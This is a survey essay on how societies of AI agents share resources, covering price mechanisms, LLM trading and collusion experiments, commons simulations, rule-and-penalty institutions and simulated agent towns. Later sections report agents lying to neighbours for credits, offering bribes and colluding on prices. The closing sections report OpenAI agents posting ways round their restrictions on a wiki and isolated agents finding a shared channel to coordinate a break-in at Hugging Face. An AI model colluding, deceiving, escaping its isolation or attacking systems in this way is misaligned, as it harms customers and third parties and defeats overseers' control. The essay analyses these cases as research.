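A detector can show that an agent took more than its share, but the share has to be set some other way. People without a common goal mostly use prices or rules for this. With a price, the resource goes to whoever will pay most, and the others keep their money. A rule limits how much everyone can take and sets a penalty for exceeding the limit.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

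Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought no planner could work out the best use of a country's resources, because the relevant facts are never all in one place. Each person knows a few of them, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them need to know which happened.

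An auction could do the same for the overnight server slot that the purchasing, sales and tax agents all want. Suppose waiting a day would cost the purchasing agent a 300-euro discount, the sales agent 200 euros and the tax agent a 50-euro late fee. The purchasing agent can outbid the others and still gain, and no agent has to explain its reasons. The bids can't form a cycle as the votes did, because amounts of money have an order. But bids depend on what each agent can afford, so an agent with a larger budget wins more often.

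In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running whole computer systems as markets, which they called agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would buy processor time and storage, and charge one another for their services. A program would pay rent for the memory it occupied and pass the cost on to the programs that used it. If none would pay, it would lose its space, so the system could clear out useless data without a central list of what was useful. The scheme depends on keeping programs sealed off from each other, so that none can read or change another's data without permission. This separation serves as a form of property rights, since a program that could take what it wanted would have no reason to pay.

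### Baum's economy of bidding programs

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a small economy of this kind and named it Hayek. Its members were very simple programs, and only one could act at a time. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Every program looks at the current state of the task and makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that acted last.
3. The winner acts, and keeps any reward that the task pays out.
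4. The next auction begins, and the winner receives whatever the next program bids.

Suppose the monthly accounts ran on these rules, with a reward of 100 for finished accounts and nothing for the steps before.

| Program | Pays for its turn | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches invoices to orders | 70 | 80 from the next program | 10 |
| Enters them in the ledger | 80 | 90 from the next program | 10 |
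| Closes the books | 90 | 100 as the reward | 10 |

Only the last program earns the reward, but each program pays the one before it, so the first also profits if its work was useful. If a rival can close the books and accepts a profit of 2, it bids 98 of the 100 reward, and more of the reward goes to the earlier programs. Programs that lose money are removed, and rich ones pay to create new programs.

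Baum attributed the machine's success to two rules. Under the first, a single program owns the whole task at any moment and gives it up only for a payment. A program that buys the task for 80 and does nothing can resell it for only about 80, and one that leaves the task in a worse state gets less than it paid. In earlier systems, designed by the computer scientist John Holland, several programs could be active at once and share a payment. If four programs split the reward of 100 equally, one that had done nothing would still collect 25. The second rule is that trades between programs never create money. If each sale added some, two programs could get rich by selling the task back and forth.

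Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that programs starting as random code learned to solve almost all problems in a block-stacking world with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods handled stacks of at most 8 blocks. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

The programs were selfish, but the economy still had a shared objective. All new money came from a reward that Baum had defined, and programs survived only if some of it reached them. Selection therefore favoured whatever raised that reward. An ordinary market has no such single reward, because its money comes from many customers who want different things.

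### Language models as traders

Language-model agents are much cleverer than Baum's programs, but that does not make them better at markets. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices and a trade takes place when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Prices moved close to the competitive level within a few rounds, although each person knew only what the good was worth to them. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

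Each market had 11 buyers with private values between $0.75 and $3.25, and 11 sellers with private costs over the same range. At a price of $2, six trades per round capture the whole possible gain of $7.50. The software picked one agent at a time to make an offer, up to 300 times a round. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, averaged over ten markets for each model.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread around $2 | Share of possible gain |
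|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |

In their worst round, the GPT-5.4 markets captured only 36 per cent of the gain, or about $2.70. Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent and then waited for the other side to give way, so the round often ended before they had traded. Longer rounds might have produced more trades. But an agent that hasn't traded has added little of what it knows to the price, so slow trading also leaves prices with less of the information Hayek valued them for.

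The smallest model did best, apparently because its buyers were willing to raise a bid by 25 cents or more at once. Struski and colleagues did not design the study to test the effect of model size and don't claim that smaller models trade better in general. The agents had instructions to maximise profit but no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of no sale. A company could easily add that guidance.

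In a market with many different products, buyers must also find the right seller. Microsoft researchers simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer might want a particular dish and a restaurant with live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers when the software showed each agent the three best matches, but agents did worse when they had to search for themselves.

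Giving customers more choice also reduced their total benefit, which fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. Most agents contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, and they usually accepted the first proposal. In a test with three identical businesses, agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time. A business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from charging less, so prices do little to direct customers to the best offer. Later models may compare offers more carefully than these 2025 models did, but results from the two larger models that Struski and colleagues tested in 2026 suggest that better reasoning alone doesn't guarantee better trading.

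*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. More agents took part in trade than people had in the same experiment, but the agents' trade was concentrated among far fewer sellers. Some seller agents kept trading at a loss when they could have stayed out.

A market of agents may also give more of the gains to those with better models. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bargained without human involvement to buy and sell employees' real belongings. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less. If they keep the proceeds, they can outbid the others next time.

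### High prices without an agreement

A market can run smoothly and still work against its customers. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover this strategy by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer) later found that language-model agents also reached prices above the competitive level.

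Sellers can also collude by dividing up the products. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built on an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms each make two goods. It uses a Cournot market, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, in which firms choose quantities and the price follows from the total. If the firms together make Q units of a good, its price is

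P = 100 − Q/2.

One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If both firms make both goods and each chooses its best quantities given the other's, the result is an equilibrium. If each firm instead makes only the good it can produce for 40, it has a monopoly in that good.

| | Units of each good | Price | Profit per firm, per round |
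|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms make both goods | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes one good | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |

A firm that breaks this division of the market can sell 20 units of the other good and earn an extra 200 in that round. If its rival then goes back to making both goods permanently, the firm loses 356 in every later round. Both firms can therefore see, without exchanging a message, that it pays to leave each other alone. With these costs, the GPT agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment divided the market in all ten reported runs. Like the criminal gang, the division is a stable order that serves its members at the expense of others, since customers pay about a tenth more and get fewer goods.

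High prices do not prove collusion. Struski and colleagues note that the usual test compares prices with the competitive level and assumes that honest traders would reach it. Their agents often did not reach it, even though they showed no sign of cooperating. Some researchers have also treated repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, but cautious agents in the double auction made changes of the same size. An investigator would need to know how the same agents behave when they cannot collude.

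### Five agents and a lake

Prices need owners, and some resources don't have any. Fish in a shared lake belong to whoever catches them first. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around this problem. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100, so that

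next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch).

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, refilling the lake. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and double to 50. The next month the agents try to take 75 tons again, which empties the lake.

| Catch per agent | Stock in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total catch in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
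| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 195 |
| 15 tons | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

If all five agents take 11 tons a month instead of 10, they destroy the fishery in the fourth month. Yet each agent has a reason to take more. If one takes 15 tons while the others take 10, it gains 5 tons immediately, while all five share the loss when next month's stock falls from 100 tons to 90.

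The models of early 2024 were bad at this. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on the fishery and on two equivalent tasks, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never managed it, and most of these usually used up the resource almost at once.

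Many of the agents seem not to have worked out how their catches would affect the stock. They did much better with a prompt that told them how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Piatti and colleagues based this prompt on the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the prompt also meant that the agents did not have to calculate the limit themselves, so the principle may have had little to do with the improvement. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

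The better groups were also fragile. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. But Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mixed strong and weak models in one group and found that the strong ones could lead the weak ones to fish more sustainably.

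### Agents that write their own laws

Newer models do better on average, but unevenly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on the same lake, with five runs each. It added a survival requirement, under which an agent that gets less than 7 tons in a round and has no savings drops out for good. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never kept all five alive, and it emptied the lake in under three rounds on average.

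In half the runs, agents could also make laws. An agent wrote a law as a short program, the software tested it on a copy of the lake, and all the agents voted. Laws that passed then ran automatically in every round. They could cap catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. The table shows how often a group reached the end of a run without anyone starving.

| Most fish the lake can hold | Sustainable catch | Needed to feed five | Success without laws | Success with laws |
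|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Haiku gained the most, going from no successes to four in five runs. Laws didn't help when fish were scarce. In the poorest lake, the catch can feed four agents but not five, so the group had to lose a member unless it had saved enough beforehand. The agents proposed many expulsions, but they passed only two of the 118 whose targets appeared on the ballot.

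Two changes raised the success rate in the poorest lake to 27.5 per cent. One was letting the agents reason at length, after which they passed more expulsions. The other was starting the group with 100 tons in a common treasury, which is enough for the whole game because the shortfall is at most 7 tons a round, or 84 tons over the 12 rounds. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived. When one agent could pass laws on its own, the success rate was only 15 per cent. Reserves may therefore matter as much as the constitution in a society of agents with conflicting interests.

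Longer reasoning doesn't always help a group. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so would not have left them worse off. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models trained for reasoning contributed less to common funds and avoided paying to punish those who cheated. Punishing a cheat benefits everyone, but only the punisher pays for it, so a selfish agent that reasons carefully leaves it to others.

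### Ostrom's conditions

People have managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for centuries without private owners or a central government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many of these cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by looking in a barn. Ostrom found eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements tended to meet, and AI agents meet some of them much more easily than others.

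| Ostrom's condition | How it applies to AI agents |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Difficult, because an owner can start more agents at will |
| Rules suit local conditions | Agents can write suitable limits, but didn't adapt them well to scarcity |
| Users can help change the rules | Easy to build, with some benefit when fish were plentiful |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Software can record every catch, but agents that judge the records may collude |
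| Penalties start small and increase | Possible if an agent keeps the same identity |
| Users can settle disputes cheaply | Probably easy, but largely untested |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Up to the agents' owners, who can overrule them |
| Large systems build on smaller groups | Possible, but largely untested |

The first condition causes the most trouble. Suppose five owners have one agent each, and each agent may catch 10 tons. If one owner starts five more agents and the total stays at 50 tons, equal shares fall to 5 tons per agent, and that owner gets 30 of the 50. Limits per agent therefore don't work unless somebody keeps track of who owns each one. Owners can evade increasing penalties in the same way, by stopping an agent that has three warnings and starting a new copy that has none.

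The seventh condition conflicts with people's wish to keep the power to correct AI. Ostrom's villages did well when the government left their rules alone, but a company that let its agents make binding rules and promised not to interfere would give up that power, and few people would consider this safe. Agents may have to manage with less independence than Ostrom's farmers and fishers had, and her cases don't show how well rules made with less independence last.

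### A public record of rules and penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a system that enforces rules without relying on agents to punish one another or have good intentions. The designers publish a file that lists every standing an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and exactly what moves an agent from one standing to another. One program, the Oracle, monitors the agents' public actions for violations. Another, the Controller, applies only the penalties in the file and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. An agent can also earn back good standing.

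Ostrom and Sue Crawford distinguished norms from rules. A norm states what members must do, and a rule also sets a penalty for not doing it. On this view, an instruction in an agent's prompt is only a norm until breaking it carries a definite penalty.

The mathematics is simple. Let u_i(a) be what agent i gets from the joint actions a, and S_i(a) the penalty it pays. Its utility under the institution is

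u_i(a) − S_i(a).

If the penalty S for violating the prescribed actions is larger than any gain from doing so, no agent benefits from violating them alone, so the prescribed actions are an equilibrium. If the Oracle detects a violation only with probability p, the expected penalty p × S must be at least as large as the gain.

In the Cournot market, firms that divide the goods between them each earn an extra 356 a round. The institution that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested first issues a warning, which costs the firm nothing. The lowest fine comes next and takes 35 per cent of the round's profit, or 630 out of 1,800. If we treat each round separately, that fine is enough to offset the average gain from dividing the goods when the Oracle catches at least 56 per cent of violations. The highest fine takes the whole profit, so catching 20 per cent of violations is enough.

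Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a pair of these. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each good.

| Version | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
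| Public rules with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. This is good evidence that telling profit-seeking agents not to collude isn't enough. The results also suggest that fines can influence agents that feel neither fear nor shame, at least when the fine reduces the number they are trying to raise.

The success of the penalties is less clear than the table suggests, because the collusion score measured specialising and dominating a good, which were among the signs that the Oracle looked for and the Controller punished. A firm could escape the fines by making some of each good while still keeping its total output low. Specialising lets each firm make what it makes most cheaply, and it harms customers only when the firms also hold back output. Total profits fell by 16 per cent under the rules, but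 that could reflect lower prices, the fines or both.

Order also depended on constant enforcement, because the threat of sanctions alone did not stop agents from breaking the rules. The institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in all.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach becomes more attractive as a society grows. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, but the designers have to check the institution only once. However, the proof shows only that no agent gains by breaking the rules alone, and agents that collude break them together. For example, two firms that both learn the Oracle's thresholds can stay just below them. The Oracle is a fixed program, so nobody can bribe it as a worker might bribe a deception detector, but it also won't detect tricks its designers didn't foresee.

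### Whose goal the rules serve

Pierucci and colleagues have the institution prescribe the actions that maximise the sum of all the agents' utilities. That sum is a global utility function, with the usual difficulty of comparing one agent's utilities with another's. In this form, the proposal still needs a common objective, but the author of the rules holds it instead of the agents. The agents don't have to share it or even know about it, because the penalties make them act as if they did.

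The penalties would work equally well for a different objective, since the proof doesn't require the prescribed actions to be the best ones. On the lake, a large enough fine can enforce a catch of 10 tons each, or 18 tons for one favoured agent and 8 for each of the others. Both leave 50 tons in the water. A cartel could use the same file, Oracle and Controller to punish members that cut their prices.

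*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) builds on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every lasting society must do four things: obtain resources, set and pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan split each function into the same four to get 16 institutions, including courts, law-making and education, then split each institution the same way to get 64 parts. He looked for these parts in OpenClaw, a network of agents that run on people's own computers and include the members of Moltbook. He found at most 19 per cent of the parts, mostly technical infrastructure, and no coordination between the institutions.

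That count shows how little OpenClaw resembles Parsons's model, but it doesn't show whether OpenClaw needs to resemble it. Ruan accepts that the theory assumes societies tend to hold together, and he accepts that deceptive agents would treat institutions as obstacles. His version also puts human values at the top, where they limit what the agents' government may decide. But a collective goal need not be a global utility function, since a village can decide to build a harbour without ranking every possible state of the village.

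Rules can also work without a shared utility function when they only set limits. A cap of 50 tons keeps the lake full, and agents can support it for different reasons, just as each of Simon's departments could guard its own threshold. The agents still have to divide the 50 tons, but they can do so by bargaining or trading shares. A cap is no longer enough when the limits can't all be met at once. In Rehm's poorest lake, the catch alone couldn't feed five agents under any rule, so any law that saved the group had to put some members' survival above others'.

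The agents had no settled view on how to vote, so whoever wrote the prompt could come close to choosing the result. Rehm gave them a fixed law to vote on and changed one sentence in the prompt. When fish were desperately scarce, 91 per cent voted for their own expulsion after reading that they had a duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after reading that they should look after themselves.

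The design of the ballot also affected which laws passed. Before each vote, the software showed the agents a law's immediate effects. An expulsion passed 8 per cent of the time when this preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion was delayed to a later round and the preview showed no victim. Many agents knew that the delayed version would expel someone, since two-thirds of those who voted on it mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. When the agents saw the law's full code instead of a summary, approval fell for both versions but was still about eight times as high for the delayed one. The person who designed the preview could therefore influence which laws passed in Rehm's society, even though only the agents had votes.

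## What happened when whole populations of agents were left to interact

Rehm's agents had one lake and one problem to solve. A few larger experiments had agents run something closer to a town, with money, neighbours and public votes, for days or weeks. In 2026, two populations of OpenAI agents organised themselves, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

### Five towns under the same laws

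The company Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. It ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each. According to the company's *Emergence World*, each agent had goals tied to its role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, but the town had no goal of its own. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The company planned to run each town for 15 days.

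Every agent's energy fell steadily, and an agent that ran out died permanently. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. It could also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them. A proposal, including one to change the constitution or remove a member, took effect if 70 per cent of the agents supported it.

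The company's paper on the experiment, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the agents' instructions. These banned violence, theft and arson in every town but set no definite penalty, so the towns began with norms rather than rules, by Crawford and Ostrom's distinction. The prompt also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to regain influence, though it then added that violence was a crime. The agents' goals conflicted by design, since the conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict" and the resource strategist could use its credits to destabilise rivals.

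The table's counts of survivors and crimes come from the company, and its vote counts come from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026), which took them from the company's charts.

| Town | Survivors (of 10) | Crimes | Proposals | Votes cast | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 332 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 161 | 73% |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 59 | 178 | 63% |
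| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 35 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | 0 | none cast |

The crime rate alone does not explain the destruction of the Grok town, because the Gemini town also had about 46 crimes a day and all its agents survived. An agent could die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on its removal, so no punch or fire killed anyone directly, though theft can make it harder for an agent to recharge. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive.

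Only the Claude town kept both its members and its laws. Its agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable, and had added 32 articles to the constitution by the end. Emergence AI sees the 98 per cent approval rate as a sign of a "rubber-stamp dynamic", in which agents took part eagerly but hardly ever disagreed.

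The voting procedure may explain part of that figure. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal needed six more votes to pass, and the town's agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting stopped as soon as a proposal had enough support, up to three agents could have opposed each measure without voting. Even so, about seven votes against in 15 days is very few for a group in which one member's job was to stir up disagreement.

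### Lies, bribes and a peaceful town

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits and would soon shut down when it still had some left. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deceptions, then checked the flagged statements against the town's records. They confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town, 4 in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5 Mini town.

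Those totals exaggerate the difference between the towns. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so it had roughly one confirmed lie a day, compared with 1.2 in the Claude town. An agent that sent the same false plea to five neighbours was also counted as lying five times. Still, a company that monitored only violence, theft and arson would have found nothing wrong in the Claude town.

The flagging model was a poor deception detector by itself. Of the 28 statements it flagged in the mixed town, 7 were not deceptions and 9 were claims that nobody could check. It wrongly flagged some agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. Punishing agents based on these flags would soon have discouraged witnesses from reporting what they saw.

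Agents often offered bribes but almost never completed the deal. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades. One involved no credits, and in the other the recipient returned the money. No bribe went through, because the payment never arrived, the agent did something else, or the money was returned. The models of corrupt supervision assume that two parties can carry out a secret deal once both would gain from it. These agents mostly failed to do so, but more capable agents might succeed.

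### One Claude agent among arsonists

Emergence AI draws its main conclusion about safety from the mixed town, where Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics". The company argues that safety is a property of the whole population, not of a model alone.

The evidence for this is thin. Akkil and colleagues attribute three offences to the two Claude agents, and one of the two, called Kade, committed all of them. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, out of more than 4,000 actions in the whole run. That looks more like retaliation against one neighbour than like an agent that had picked up the local customs. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper counts in the mixed town. (The company's web page gives 352. The paper leaves out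 failed attempts, which may account for the difference.)

The Grok agents' offence rate differed more between towns, and in the other direction. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, perhaps because fewer of their neighbours there hit back. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and agents on the same model could differ a great deal. Flora's rate was 7.8 per cent, while that of a third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, was 0.6 per cent despite its instructions.

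Agents in the mixed town also organised to welcome a member that didn't exist. As the population shrank, they passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the decision as carried out. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing a welcome procedure, a law on preserving the town's founding history, and an open letter to the newcomer.

An agent called Mira attracted the most attention by voting for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tyl places the event in the Gemini town, but this is hard to reconcile with that town's ten survivors, so it may have happened in the mixed town or in another run. One sentence in the prompt largely decided how Rehm's agents voted on their own expulsion, so a single vote like Mira's is weak evidence of what an agent would do under other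 instructions.

### How much the towns prove

Emergence AI ran each town several times but hasn't said how many, and its figures come from one representative run per town. It reports that the broad pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied. Without the results of the other runs, readers can't tell how much the numbers varied or whether a Grok town ever came close to surviving.

The company also used older, mostly cheap models because each town needed so many model calls, and the Grok agents ran on a version without step-by-step reasoning. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the best models from the same developers would behave. Fortune (2026) describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, and the company ends its account by calling for formally verified safety architectures. It has a commercial reason to emphasise failures that ordinary training doesn't prevent,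 although it has released its prompts and logs so others can check them.

With those reservations, the towns show that identical laws and roles can lead to very different societies depending on the model. A written ban with no fixed penalty was enough to restrain ten Claude agents but had little effect on ten Gemini agents. The Claude agents also kept order for 15 days without any common goal in their instructions.

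The single-model town is a weaker example than it seems, because all ten agents were copies of a model that Anthropic had trained to behave in certain ways. That shared training may have served much the same purpose as a shared goal. The mixed town is closer to a population with separate origins, and it lost seven of its ten members.

### Worlds where agents leave things behind

Emergence World provided its agents with a town hall and a voting procedure. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave agents little more than a grid with food on it. An agent had to eat to survive, and even a well-fed one died at the end of a fixed lifespan. It could give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or spend energy on an offspring with a slightly altered personality. It could also leave written notes on the grid, which other agents could read,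 change or destroy, even after it died.

Some agents used these notes to claim authority. In one run, an agent left a note ordering everyone to report to a certain square and threatening "decisive action" against those who refused. Over the next hundred or so time steps, agents left other notes calling for independence and free collaboration. A later note again demanded obedience and threatened to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. This was an attempt at an institution, but the notes show no sign that anyone enforced the threats.

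Agents built on other notes more peacefully. In one chain, they recorded whom they had met, then proposed working together, and eventually wrote a formal protocol for sharing energy that drew on separate notes about where food grew. *TerraLingua* reports cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government across its runs. A language model called the AI Anthropologist produced much of the interpretation, including which notes descended from which. Its interpretations may be right, but a model trained on human history could easily misread a handful of similar notes as a political movement.

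Cognizant opened its TerraLingua world to outside agents in July 2026. The company's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) reports that agents in earlier runs had challenged authority and spread misinformation, which surprised the team that built the world.

A lasting record seems to help even a very small group. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) put together three agents that remembered nothing from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text that kept decaying. Without being told to, they cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store, and wrote texts that grew more complex over time. Much of what held the group together was outside the agents, as with the devices in SwarmWorld.

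Shaastra, a science magazine, reports that the AI Village had been running for 435 days, four hours at a time. Smallville, the 2023 Stanford simulation that started this line of research, put 25 agents in a small town for 48 hours. Its agents made friends and asked one another out on dates after a researcher had suggested a Valentine's Day party. A longer run gives slow changes time to appear, but a year of operation shows only that people kept the computers running, unless the agents also had to maintain something themselves.

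### Two views of Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, drew hundreds of thousands of them in early 2026, and researchers who studied it reached opposite conclusions. Tomer Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has spent years studying how people communicate in disasters, compares their findings in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026).

One large analysis, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found that Moltbook looked like a social network but didn't work as one. Most agents never returned to a discussion they had started, agents replied to each other far less than people do on comparable sites, and most comments were irrelevant to the argument they were supposed to answer. But two other research groups found agents that traded in their own tokens, declared themselves sovereign, formed movements resembling religions and wrote manifestos on how to govern.

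Tomer Simon suggests that the studies describe different parts of the same population. That is plausible, because the first measures what a typical agent does, while the others look for anything remarkable. A religion with 500 followers on a network of 500,000 agents would be a real group but would hardly change the average.

Cognizant, which is promoting its own world, compares Moltbook to a conversation because few ideas there last long enough to affect what happens later. A manifesto there may also just reflect how a user steered the agent. Neither the empty comments nor the manifestos show whether agents can run anything together, because nothing on Moltbook depended on it.

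### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Two unplanned incidents in 2026 came closer to a real test. In May, OpenAI agents with timed research tasks began editing a dormant German-language wiki about programming, although they were supposed to read the web without changing it. The site had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years. The agents made about 17,000, under more than 3,700 names they chose, and used the pages to share answers and ways around their restrictions. One agent could use several names, so the number of agents is unknown.

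The larger incident happened during a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a shared space and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Over several days, around 700 of them used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title gives the dates of the visit as 7 to 13 July.

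According to Tomer Simon, the first message came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. Several invented the same way of exchanging messages without having seen it in use.

Nobody had assigned these agents roles, but some began to direct others. An agent called PHASEONE10841 helped set up the main message board and later passed its accumulated work to another, PHASEONE[big], which came to direct hundreds of agents. PHASEONE[big] issued a large share of the assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) notes that PHASEONE[big] asked others to take over work and did not seek full control. Several other agents also acted as coordinators, and PHASEONE[big] was not the main coordinator in the break-in.

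The agents also developed conventions for identifying themselves, replying, and managing shared resources. An agent could mark itself as the owner of a resource, or post HOLD, VETO or STOP to halt an action. On the wiki, when a moderator started deleting pages, agents made backup copies under a common naming scheme. These conventions often worked, but agents also came into conflict and overwrote one another's work.

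Anyone could post under any name, which caused trouble. One agent noted that it had "accidentally impersonated" another. About 19 agents responded by publishing cryptographic keys, which let others check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. The group produced several hundred signed messages, but agents didn't always check the signatures. Fewer than 2 per cent of the population adopted this remedy, so it was not a rule of the whole society.

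### Promises, sacrifice and dissent

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to crash or end their own runs, so that others could use the results. One set up a program to collect information it would never see and, in the investigators' paraphrase, reasoned that doing so "would be altruistic". Tomer Simon points out that such words don't establish a motive, because a model's description of its reasons may not match the process that produced its behaviour.

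The sacrifices were also not always spontaneous. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. These agents had less to lose, so choosing them made sense for the group. Grinbaum describes an agent called KAM1196A, which promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then asked for a delay. When another agent reminded it to keep its commitment, it agreed.

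Grinbaum interprets this as a loop in which agents create an order together and then treat it as an authority above them. He adds that such authority need not be legitimate. KAM1196A yielded to a reminder, and the published accounts do not establish that anyone could enforce a command. The order therefore seems to have rested more on conventions and promises than on institutions. It still outlasted individual agents, since successors took over their projects and newcomers adopted their rules.

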